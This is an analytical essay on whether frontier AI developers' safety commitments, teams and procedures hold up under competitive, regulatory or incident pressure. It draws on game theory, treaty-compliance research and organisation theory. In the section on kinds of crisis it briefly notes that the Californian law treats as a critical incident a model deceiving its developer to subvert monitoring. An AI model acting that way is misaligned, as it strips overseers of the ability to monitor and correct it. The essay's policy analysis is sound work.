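# Does AI developers' conduct in calm periods predict their conduct in a crisis?

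## What would it mean for calm conduct to predict crisis conduct?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 they have published promises about how they will handle dangerous models and built teams to keep those promises. They did much of this when it required little sacrifice. Outsiders mostly have to judge from what the companies have done so far whether they will take the same care when it means losing a lead, a contract or several months of work. How good that evidence is depends partly on what "predict" means.

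### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's copy, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added new protections. A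 model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

The typical promise in these policies is an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. For example, if a model could coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that a determined user could not get that advice out of it, and that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The developer would have to wait until it could do both. Waiting is expensive,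 and not every company has promised to do it. METR's survey found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies.

How firmly do such promises bind? *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is either impossible or costly. By that standard a policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes hardly qualifies, unless the rewriting itself has a price. It does have some price. Under the Californian law a large frontier developer must comply with its own published framework, and if it makes a material change it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid the change. (A statement that costs nothing to make and nothing to break is what economists call cheap talk.)

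Some promises also come with an escape clause. The Carnegie Endowment suggests one for early voluntary commitments. It would let a developer stop complying if another actor that isn't complying is close to building more capable models. A developer can therefore drop a safeguard without breaking its promise, so "conduct" here means the care a developer actually takes, whatever its policy allows.

### Why the research window raises the stakes

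The research window is the period when AI systems are useful for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) but not yet catastrophically dangerous. During that period a developer will have a large supply of AI labour, which it can spend on alignment or on making the next model more capable.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI systems in their safety work as those systems improve. In the summary of her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, none of the companies has committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour to safety, and competitive pressure could be irresistible when the time came to do so. Without a stated figure to hold a developer to, forecasts of its conduct have to rely mostly on its earlier behaviour.

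### Calm and crisis

A calm period is a time when a developer sacrifices little by keeping its safety commitments. A crisis is a time when keeping a commitment would require a significant sacrifice and the developer must decide urgently. Neither definition depends on the public mood, so a developer can be in the news every day and still be in a calm period if nothing it has promised conflicts with what it wants to do.

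Scholars of international treaties learned to judge compliance by how much a treaty requires states to change their behavior. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) pointed out that this is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

A small inequality shows why this matters. Let *k* be the cost of keeping a safeguard at a given moment, *v* the value the developer itself places on the safeguard, and *b* the extra price it would pay for dropping it because of earlier promises and preparations (resignations, say, or a fine). The developer keeps the safeguard when

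*v* + *b* ≥ *k*.

In a calm period *k* is close to zero, so nearly every developer passes the test. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from a pass about whether *v* + *b* would cover a large *k*.

Four kinds of event can make *k* large.

- **A rival's advance.** A competitor releases a better model, or is about to, and each week spent on safeguards costs customers and position. This is the case that escape clauses anticipate.
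- **An incident.** A model causes harm or slips out of its developer's control. The Californian law counts among its "critical safety incidents" a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer may have to stop profitable work and admit fault. An incident also makes the danger visible, though, which can strengthen the people inside the company who want more caution.
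- **A capability threshold.** A model reaches the "if" of an if-then commitment and the "then" falls due. Here the developer usually runs the tests that decide whether the moment has come. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's own argument that its old policy created a perverse incentive: since declaring a threshold reached would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, the company had a reason not to declare it.
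- **A government's demand.** A government wants a developer to lift a limit on what its models may do, for instance in military use, and backs the demand with contracts or legal powers. A government that insists on more care makes the promise easier to keep, so its pressure is not a crisis in this sense.

These pressures can arrive together. If a developer reaches a threshold in the same month that a rival overtakes it, an observer will struggle to tell which pressure it was responding to.

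### What counts as calm conduct

Statements, such as voluntary commitments and the text of safety frameworks, are the easiest conduct to observe. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that in 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from a group of AI companies that grew to 15. The commitments included information sharing, public reporting on capabilities, and research on societal risks.

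Spending is harder to fake than a statement, because a developer that hires security engineers or reserves computing power for alignment research gives up resources it could have used elsewhere, even when no rival is close. Statements and spending are easy to confuse on paper. For example, one of the White House commitments concerned empowering internal trust and safety teams, but that is still only a statement until someone has the budget and authority to do it.

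Practised procedures are routines that staff have carried out on real models, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before a launch or escalating a suspected violation through an anonymous channel. A procedure that has once delayed a product is better evidence of crisis conduct than one that exists only in a document, because staff know how it works and managers have already accepted a delay to follow it.

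### Keeping one's level, or keeping one's place

"Calm conduct predicts crisis conduct" can mean that a developer stays as careful in a crisis as it was before. A weaker meaning is that the more careful developers remain more careful than the others, even if all of them become less careful. Three imaginary companies show the difference.

| Share of computing power spent on safety | Calm period | Crisis |
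|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20% | 8% |
| Company B | 10% | 4% |
| Company C | 5% | 1% |

The companies kept their rank order even though each cut its share by at least 60%, so their earlier shares predicted their order exactly but their levels badly. The order can also reverse while levels barely change. If three companies start at 12%, 11% and 10% and end at 10%, 11% and 12%, no level has moved by more than two points.

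Which sense matters depends on the decision being made. A researcher choosing an employer wants to know the rank order, while a legislator deciding whether voluntary promises are enough wants to know the level, because a model is no less dangerous just because its developer is more careful than the competition. If alignment research needed 15% of computing power to keep pace, Company A would have looked safe in the calm period, but none of the three companies would be safe in the crisis.

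Rank order is also easy to overinterpret when there are few companies. Three developers can be ranked in only six ways, so the order would stay the same by chance one time in six.

### Screening and constraint

Developers who are careful in calm periods might stay more careful than others in a crisis for two reasons. Their early conduct may work as a screen, revealing what they are already like and so carrying information about *v* in the inequality. Or it may work as a constraint, changing what they will do later by raising *b*, or by lowering *k* because the tools and staff are already in place.

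The vocabulary comes from a dispute about the International Monetary Fund. States that accept Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, and signatories generally restrict them less than other states do. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, the political scientist Jana von Stein (2005) asked whether signing caused this difference. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, comparing the two groups afterwards reveals little about the drug's effect. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, she found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% before they signed, beginning about four years earlier. She concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

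Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Only governments that expect to comply will sign, and once they have signed, they would damage their reputation by breaking the treaty when conditions worsen. Governments may even reform early because they intend to sign, which makes the early change part of the treaty's effect. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that most of the gap between von Stein's estimate and Simmons's earlier, larger one came from other modelling choices. With those choices held fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimated effect only from about 16 percentage points to 13 for countries one year past their last restriction. The uncertainty range around the lower figure included zero, however.

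Three decades of data on more than a hundred countries did not settle that argument, so statistics on a dozen AI developers over three years will not settle it either. Individual cases can still help. The most useful case would be a developer that reluctantly took on a commitment because its staff or customers insisted, and then met a crisis. If it kept the commitment anyway, constraint is the more likely explanation.

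What to do about early commitments depends on whether they screen developers or constrain them. If they only screen, getting a reluctant developer to sign a framework doesn't change that developer, and signing no longer distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. Screening still helps people decide whom to trust, but only constraint gives a reason to push a developer into early commitments for the sake of its later behaviour. The Carnegie Endowment hoped that voluntary frameworks would lead to law, which would also constrain developers by adding a penalty to *b*.

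### Two rival views

On one view, developers will abandon even sincere promises when keeping them means falling behind rivals. Their calm conduct would then show only how they behave without the pressure that decides their conduct in a crisis. Safety spending is a cost that rivals can undercut, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues, and when one company lowers its standards the others have a market incentive to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. A developer that wants to be careful may decide that holding back would leave the frontier to someone worse. Even in advocating if-then commitments, the Carnegie Endowment cautions against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. The pressure should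 be greatest in the research window, when a few months' lead might compound. A joint statement on automated AI research, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes every company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

The opposing view is that what developers build early persists even when they abandon the promises that came with it. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy an "internal forcing function", meaning that the policy made a fast-growing company treat safeguards as a condition of launching models. By its own account, it developed better classifiers, programs that block dangerous content going into or coming out of a model, to meet the policy's requirements on chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund note that these protections stayed in place in February 2026 even as Anthropic dropped its commitment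 to pause. Keeping a safeguard running takes less work than building it did, and anyone who decides to remove it has to defend that decision to colleagues. In an urgent crisis, managers have little time to invent anything, so they will rely on the teams and routines they already have. A developer that enters the research window with an established alignment group has people who know what to do with a sudden supply of AI labour and who will ask for a share of it. A developer without such a group would have to start hiring during the months when it had the least attention to spare.

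## Why would a developer break a promise it meant to keep?

Suppose a frontier developer promises to pause if one of its models reaches some dangerous capability, then carries on when a model reaches it. Sometimes the developer will never have meant to keep the promise. But a promise can fail in at least three other ways, and in each of them the people who made it may have been sincere. These failures need different remedies. A binding contract would prevent some of them, but in other cases it would only force the developer to do something pointless.

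### Cheap talk

How much can anyone learn from a promise if the promiser loses nothing by making or breaking it? Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that the sender will indicate only which of several broad ranges the truth falls into, and that the messages can be more informative when the two sides want similar things.

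The standard textbook case of their model can be adapted to AI. In this version, developers differ in how careful they will be in a crisis, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows its own value. The public wants its trust in each developer to equal that value, while each developer wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the trust it wants and the trust given. If developers can say anything without penalty, their messages can sort them into at most two groups. Those below 0.3 call themselves fairly careful, and those above 0.3 call themselves very careful. The public trusts each group at its average, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so it has no reason to switch groups. If developers wanted 0.25 more trust than they deserved, the public would learn nothing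 from their messages.

So cheap talk can carry some information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that nobody should ever believe it and the view that it generally works. Developers' statements have some value because developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much revenue is worth giving up to avoid one. Many safety promises also carry some penalty if broken. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers statements that fall between cheap talk and claims that anyone can verify, and a published framework with some legal force is one of these.

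### A planner who changes its mind

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a planner whose preferences change as a date approaches. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate will always rank two future events the same way, but with other patterns of discounting the ranking can reverse as the events get closer.

For example, a developer might give everything in the future half the weight of the present. In January it considers a pause in July that would have a downside of 10 and prevent harm of 15 in August. Both lie in the future, so it compares 5 with 7.5 and promises to pause. In July the downside is immediate and counts in full, while the harm still counts for half. The developer now compares 10 with 7.5 and does not pause, even though it has learned nothing new since January.

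A planner that foresees this can bind itself in advance or, if that isn't possible, make only plans it will follow. People pay for such restraints. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* cites Alfred Marshall's observation that poor households bought coal in small amounts at retail prices when they could have kept a cheaper stock at home. A funding round or a quarterly target can give a company's managers a similar bias toward the present, even though a company doesn't have impulses as a person does.

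### When the promise has already done its work

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a planner with fixed preferences that takes the whole future into account can still break its promises. The plan that was best when the planner made it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, which economists call time inconsistency.

Patents are one example. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly, and they believe it and spend years at work. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only makes the product more expensive, so the best policy from then on is to withdraw the monopoly. The government's goals haven't changed, but it made the promise to get people to invent, and they already have.

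The general argument has two periods. In the first, people make decisions *x*₁, such as whether to start inventing, based partly on the policy *π*₂ they expect in the second. In the second, the government sets *π*₂ and people make further decisions *x*₂. Let *S* be the value to society of the whole outcome.

A government that could bind itself in the first period would count three effects of *π*₂ on *S*: the direct effect, the effect through *x*₂, and the effect through *x*₁, since people who expect a different policy act differently beforehand. A government that waits until the second period counts only the direct effect and the effect through *x*₂, because it can no longer change *x*₁. The term it leaves out is

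(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁).

The best policy to announce differs from the best policy to carry out unless one of two factors is zero. The first is how much the expected policy changes people's earlier decisions. The second is how much those decisions matter, both directly and through what people do later.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period given what has already happened. In general, society does worse under a consistent policy than under one the government could bind itself to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that this can happen without a conflict between government and citizens or an unforeseen shock.

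People can also predict the reversal. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain and says it won't pay for levees there. But levees become worth building once there are houses to protect, and people build the houses because they know this.

For a frontier developer, the first period is the calm one. The developer publishes a framework that includes a promise to pause. Safety-minded researchers choose it over other employers, customers trust it with their business, and regulators hold off because it seems to have the problem under control. The developer gets all of these benefits before it has to pause. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the researchers have joined and the customers have built their software around the developer's products. A legislature that started drafting a law that week would probably need many months.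 Pausing can't win the developer trust it already has, so its remaining reasons to pause are the harm that pausing would avoid and whatever it would lose later by breaking its word.

Those later losses may be large, because the developer has to hire again next month and renew its contracts next year, and researchers can resign. Kydland and Prescott's argument therefore applies best where people can't easily undo what they did because they trusted the promise, as when regulators have already put off acting for a year or employees would forfeit valuable shares by leaving.

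It is also unclear why anyone relied on the promise. In the two-period model, people foresee what the government will do, so the government gains nothing from an empty promise. If researchers and regulators did act on a developer's promise, they either misjudged the developer or had some reason to think that breaking its word would harm it.

### A promise that fits the wrong world

A developer can also make a promise that turns out to be a mistake. The capability it chose as a threshold may prove harmless, or nobody may be able to build the safeguard it promised. The developer may also have wrongly assumed that its rivals would make the same promise. Holding the developer to the original text could then waste effort or increase the danger.

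A change in circumstances is the most flattering explanation, so a developer that breaks a promise has an incentive to offer it. One check is whether the developer could have foreseen the change. In 2023 it could have predicted that it would have competitors, but not exactly which tests a model would pass three years later. Another check is whether it replaces the old promise with one that is about as demanding.

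| Explanation | What changed before the due date | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing important | Vague wording, little spending on preparation, resistance to any binding version |
| Present bias | The cost became immediate | Repeated postponement, with fresh promises for later dates |
| Time inconsistency | Other people had already relied on the promise | Care while there is trust still to win, and support beforehand for rules that bind |
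| Mistaken promise | The developer learned something it had not expected | Revision even when no deadline is near, and an equally demanding replacement |

### What a pause costs as the company grows

A developer could keep a promise one year and break it the next without becoming any less careful. It pauses if the value it places on the safeguard (*v*) plus the cost of breaking its word (*b*) is at least the cost of pausing (*k*). Suppose it has promised to pause for a month, and *v* + *b* is $1 billion. A full month's revenue is a rough upper bound on *k*.

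Anthropic would keep the promise while its annual revenue was below $12 billion, or $1 billion a month, and break it above that level. In early 2025 its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year, or about $80 million a month, so it would have kept the promise with a wide margin. By May 2026 its revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, or $3.9 billion a month, so it would have broken the same promise.

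The upper bound is crude. A company that pauses training can go on selling its existing models, so it may lose very little revenue during the month. If the pause cost it a quarter of a month's revenue, *k* would be about $0.98 billion at the later date, and the company would keep its promise, but only just. The bound also covers only sales lost during the pause. A customer who moves to a better rival model may stay away for years, and that loss could exceed a month's revenue.

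Holding *b* fixed while the company grows 47-fold is also odd, because a larger company has more customers to disappoint and gets more attention from regulators. The table keeps the original $1 billion and adds a penalty proportional to annual revenue.

| Assumption | Revenue of $1bn a year | Revenue of $47bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pause costs a full month's revenue, no added penalty | $1bn against $0.08bn: keeps | $1bn against $3.9bn: breaks |
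| Pause costs a quarter of a month's revenue, no added penalty | $1bn against $0.02bn: keeps | $1bn against $0.98bn: just keeps |
| Full month, added penalty of 5% of annual revenue | $1.05bn against $0.08bn: keeps | $3.35bn against $3.9bn: breaks |
| Full month, added penalty of 10% of annual revenue | $1.1bn against $0.08bn: keeps | $5.7bn against $3.9bn: keeps |

A month is about 8.3% of a year, so if the added penalty is at least that share of annual revenue, the developer keeps the promise however large its revenue grows. If the penalty is a smaller share, the developer breaks the promise once its revenue is large enough. Nobody has measured this penalty for AI developers. The value *v* may also rise, because the models that bring in $47 billion a year are more capable than their predecessors and could do more damage.

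### What rivals change

So far we have assumed that the developer decides alone. Rivals can lower *v* as well as raise *k*, because a pause avoids a harm only if nobody else goes on to cause it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the limiting case of the effect on *v*. If a catastrophe would hit every player, its risk appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so the prospect of a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. The argument is much weaker for a developer that believes its own pause would noticeably lower the odds of catastrophe.

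*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which developers can influence the risk of "doom". Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Bueno de Mesquita et al. assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom is a real possibility.

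If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for each firm, but they race anyway. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm that stays out would suffer from the catastrophe too, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra into safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous.

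A firm can still benefit from going slower in this model. If it convincingly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. The firm gives up some of its chance of winning in return for a safer race, and it gains overall when its rivals slow down enough to make up for what it gave up. The whole benefit comes from their response, so they have to believe the commitment. But once they have slowed down, the firm has a new opportunity to overtake them, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described. Unless something stops the firm from doing so, its rivals have little reason to slow down in the first place.

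The model may also explain why executives might call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds everyone would let each company be more careful without falling behind.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, include promise-breakers in a model of a race. Two teams compete for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves at a higher speed *s* but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is much larger than any income earned during the race, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe team takes the entire prize from a safe one, so teams that copy whatever succeeds will settle on safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams move 50% faster,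 the thresholds are about 33% and 78%, and between them both teams end up unsafe even though they would do better if both were safe.

Han and colleagues then let the teams pledge to be safe before the race starts. Some teams pledge only to exploit partners who will be safe under an agreement. The pledges work only when someone punishes the teams that break them, which in the model means slowing them down. The punishment can come from an outside institution or from the betrayed team, which loses some of its own speed by punishing. Teams that never pledged face no penalty, so the scheme doesn't discourage fast development where the risk is low and speed benefits everyone.

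### Making a promise expensive to break

A developer that wants to be believed can send a costly signal, which is an action that someone insincere would lose too much by taking. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of costly signal.

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that will be embarrassing or expensive to abandon. A developer might announce a precise threshold and invite an outside auditor to say when a model has crossed it.
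- **Sunk costs** are costs that the developer pays at the start and can't recover, such as the cost of building a secure testing facility.
- **Instalment costs** continue over time. A developer could agree to let inspectors check every year how it uses its chips.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the developer can earn them back by behaving as it said it would. Designing models that people can interpret more easily is expensive at first and may pay off later if the company keeps using the method.

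Tying hands raises *b*, so it constrains the eventual decision. Sunk costs reveal something about *v*, but money a company has already spent gives it no reason to pause later. That spending changes its conduct only if it bought something that makes the safeguard cheaper to keep, such as a testing facility rather than a donation to a university. Instalment costs keep the information up to date, because outsiders can see when a developer stops paying.

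A signal's cost also has to be large for the company that sends it. A $10 million safety grant is 1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and about 0.02% for one that earns $47 billion, so the same grant is much weaker evidence about the larger company.

### When should a promise have an exit?

A promise with no exceptions is the strongest kind of commitment, but it is a poor choice if the promise might turn out to be a mistake, and it may not be credible. Few people would expect a developer to stop work while a reckless competitor was weeks from finishing, so an unconditional promise to do so may make people doubt the rest of the policy. Adding an escape clause removes the least believable part of the promise to protect the credibility of the rest.

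The difficulty is setting the penalty for using the escape clause. Suppose a pause would prevent harm worth 3 to the world, of which the developer would bear only 0.5. The pause usually costs the developer 1 but occasionally costs 10. Ideally, the developer would pause when the cost is 1 and be excused when it is 10. If using the clause carries no penalty, the developer uses it every time, because even a cost of 1 exceeds the 0.5 it would bear. If the penalty is 20, the developer never uses the clause and pauses even when that wastes resources. With a penalty of 2.5, it pauses whenever the cost is 3 or less, which is the right result in both cases. In general, the penalty should equal the part of the harm that would fall on other people.

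No one can calculate that figure for an AI catastrophe, but a developer can still make its exit clause burdensome to use. It might have to publish its evidence, get an independent board's consent, or accept extra inspections for as long as it relies on the clause.

The trigger should also be something that outsiders can check and that the developer can't bring about or simply declare. A clause about rivals, such as the one in Anthropic's policy, meets this standard poorly because companies keep their progress secret and each has reason to believe that the others are close. If two developers have matching clauses, either can drop a safeguard because it believes the other is about to pull ahead, and the other can then cite this as its reason to do the same.

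### Does safety work survive only while it is cheap?

A harsher theory extends this reasoning from promises to everything a developer does for safety. On this theory, the pursuit of power and more capable models drives a developer. Its safety teams, its policies and its leaders' image of themselves as responsible persist because they seldom interfere with that pursuit. The staff can be sincere, and their research can visibly change the company's products. But whenever a safety measure would seriously slow the company down, managers weaken or drop it, then find a reason to call that responsible. Employees who can't accept the reason leave. OpenAI's reported failure to deliver the computing power it had pledged to its Superalignment team fits this theory.

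The theory predicts that no developer will ever give up anything substantial for safety. But it is hard to refute, because a defender can explain almost any sacrifice as a way to get good publicity. A convincing counterexample would need a large loss that the developer had no reason to expect to recover. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most obvious candidate.

A more serious objection is that the theory treats all burdens alike. Developers mind some far more than others, and they mind delay most, because they can buy more chips and hire more people but can't recover lost time. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. Giving 5% of the computing power to a safety team would then slow the remaining work by about 2.5%, which adds nine or ten days to a year-long project. A safety review that held up the release for a month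 would cause about three times as much delay, even if it used hardly any computing power. The people building the next model might therefore resist the review much more strongly than the loss of computing power.

If that is right, a large safety team can survive in a company that won't tolerate delays. Such a team could still do valuable work, depending on how it uses its resources, because 5% of a frontier developer's computing power is an enormous amount for alignment research. A sceptic can fairly object that a company looking for a cheap way to appear safe would also fund a team that never holds anything up. The work most at risk is what has to happen between finishing a model and releasing it, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and fixing the problems found. A developer under pressure could cut that from six weeks to one without dismissing any safety researchers.

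## Why would early teams, norms and procedures outlast the pressure?

A working procedure takes longer to abandon than a chief executive's promise, because engineers have already written software around it, managers have hired people to run it and customers expect the results. Organisation theorists have several explanations for why such habits last, but they don't agree about what a crisis does to them.

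### How a habit becomes hard to remove

Path dependence is a process in which early choices make later departures from them increasingly difficult. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which has dominated for more than a century although more efficient layouts exist. The economist Brian Arthur published the first formal model of path dependence in 1989. His model depends on increasing returns, meaning that a person gains more by choosing an option when more people have already chosen it.

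Suppose teams at a developer choose, one after another, between two testing methods, A and B. Half the teams prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each team gets a benefit of 5 from its preferred method or 3 from the other, plus 0.5 for every earlier team that chose the same one, because it can borrow their code. At first each team picks the method it prefers. But once A is five teams ahead, the extra code to borrow adds 2.5 to A's benefit, which outweighs the 2 that a team preferring B loses by choosing A. From then on every team chooses A. If more of the teams that prefer B had happened to arrive early, later teams would all have chosen B instead.

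A company differs from a market because its managers can order everyone to switch. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) adapts the theory to allow for this and describes three phases in which an organisation's options narrow. An imaginary developer that tests its models for hacking skills might go through them as follows.

In the **preformation phase**, the company's history narrows its options slightly, but many remain. Three researchers start testing each new model because one of them used to work in computer security. The tests take ten working days, and nobody requires them. Then a manager who is nervous about a launch asks to see the results, and the manager of the next launch copies her checklist. A small event like this can start a self-reinforcing process.

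In the **formation phase**, four mechanisms make the habit more attractive each time the company repeats it. The testers learn to do the job in three days (a learning effect). Other teams plan their work around the testing dates, which makes it easier to cooperate (a coordination effect). Security engineers use the results to set the model's filters, so the tests and filters are worth more together than apart (a complementarity). Staff bring test results to launch meetings without being asked, because they expect their colleagues to do the same and don't want to look careless (an adaptive expectation). Managers could still choose a different approach, but they have less and less reason to.

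In the **lock-in phase**, the release software blocks any model that has no test result, the company employs eight full-time testers, and its contracts promise large customers a report. Running the tests takes three working days, but removing them would now take ten, because engineers would have to change the software and lawyers would have to renegotiate the contracts. A manager rushing to answer a rival's launch will run the tests because that is quicker.

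Repetition has made the safeguard easier to keep (a lower *k*) and harder to drop (a higher *b*), even if the developer in this example cares no more about safety than it did at the start. This is therefore constraint rather than screening. A separate team that nobody else depends on may never become this hard to drop, which could help explain how OpenAI could disband its Superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

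Lock-in also protects a safeguard much less well from managers who plan several launches ahead than from managers rushing to make the next one. Removing the tests takes ten days once, while running them takes three days at every launch, so a company that expects at least four more launches would save time by removing them.

People can also keep a routine in name while doing less of it. Sydow and colleagues describe lock-in as a corridor in which the basic pattern is fixed but staff have some freedom in how they carry it out. Release software can check that a test result exists, but it can't easily check how hard the testers tried to find a problem. If they spent one day testing instead of three, the procedure would look the same from outside.

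A routine can become useless even when people follow it faithfully. Sydow and colleagues include potential inefficiency in their definition of path dependence, because an organisation that is locked in can't easily adopt something better. For example, a company might still require a test designed for chatbots after moving on to models that act autonomously for hours. Staff would still run the test, but the results would be falsely reassuring.

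### What founders leave behind

Imprinting is the lasting effect of an organisation's founding conditions on its structure and habits. The pattern is there from the beginning, whereas path dependence starts with a choice whose consequences nobody foresees. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed the idea of imprinting in 1965, and Marquis and Tilcsik (2013) extended it to later "sensitive periods", when an organisation is unusually open to influence. A developer might therefore pick up lasting habits during its first big product launch, as well as from its founders.

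In a related theory, structural inertia, Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1984) argued that organisations survive by being reliable and accountable, which requires stable routines, and that these routines make them slow to change. The mission and the form of authority resist change most, followed by core technology and marketing strategy. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) repeats the original example of a university, which changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily difficult to switch from the liberal arts to vocational training.

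A particular safety test at a frontier developer is probably like the textbooks, since staff can replace it without feeling that they work for a different company. A safety mission seems more like the curriculum. But if the mission is broad enough to justify both pausing and racing ahead, the developer can switch from one to the other without its staff feeling that the mission has changed.

### The Stanford start-ups

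The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is a useful test of these ideas because it followed young technology firms. The firms were in Silicon Valley, had at least ten employees, and were mostly no more than ten years old. They worked in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical or biological technology. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, report that 173 firms took part and that the typical firm was six years old when researchers first visited, in 1994 or 1995.

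The researchers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model, if any, the founders had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. The answers differed on what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would select them, and how it would coordinate their work. These three dimensions allow 36 combinations, but many answers matched or nearly matched one of five models. The table covers the 153 firms where both people gave usable answers, and it counts each near match under the closest model.

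| Founder's model | What keeps staff | Basis for hiring | Coordination | Firms | Same model in 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 50 | 52% |
| Commitment | Belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 21 | 71% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 15 | 53% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 10 | 40% |
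| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 9 | 67% |
| No clear model | Varied | Varied | Varied | 48 | 54% |

About 56% of the firms were still in the category they started in. The commitment model, in which employees feel they belong to something like a family, lasted best, and none of the firms founded on it had become a bureaucracy.

Firms that changed their model lost more staff. Average turnover across the 101 firms with usable figures was about 13% a year. Baron and colleagues' simplest regression implies annual turnover of about 7% at a firm that had kept its founder's model and about 21% at one that had changed it in all three ways. (Baron and colleagues report a difference of only 3.92 percentage points because their regression predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the effect of the change without first adding it to the baseline.) The effect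 remained after the researchers controlled for a firm's age, size, industry and changes of chief executive.

Long-serving employees seem to have left in the greatest numbers. For each additional part of the model a firm had changed, the share of its staff with at least five years' tenure was about 4.6 percentage points lower. Baron and colleagues are cautious about saying the changes caused the departures, because they didn't know exactly when each firm had changed its model. Some firms may have changed it because people were already leaving.

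Hannan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by first measuring whether firms had changed their founder's model, then following them until June 2001. Of 154 firms, 28 failed. Firms that had changed the model had roughly three times the risk of failing at any given time, but were not clearly more or less likely to list on the stock market. Some hidden weakness might still have caused both the change and the failure, but the researchers looked for one and didn't find it.

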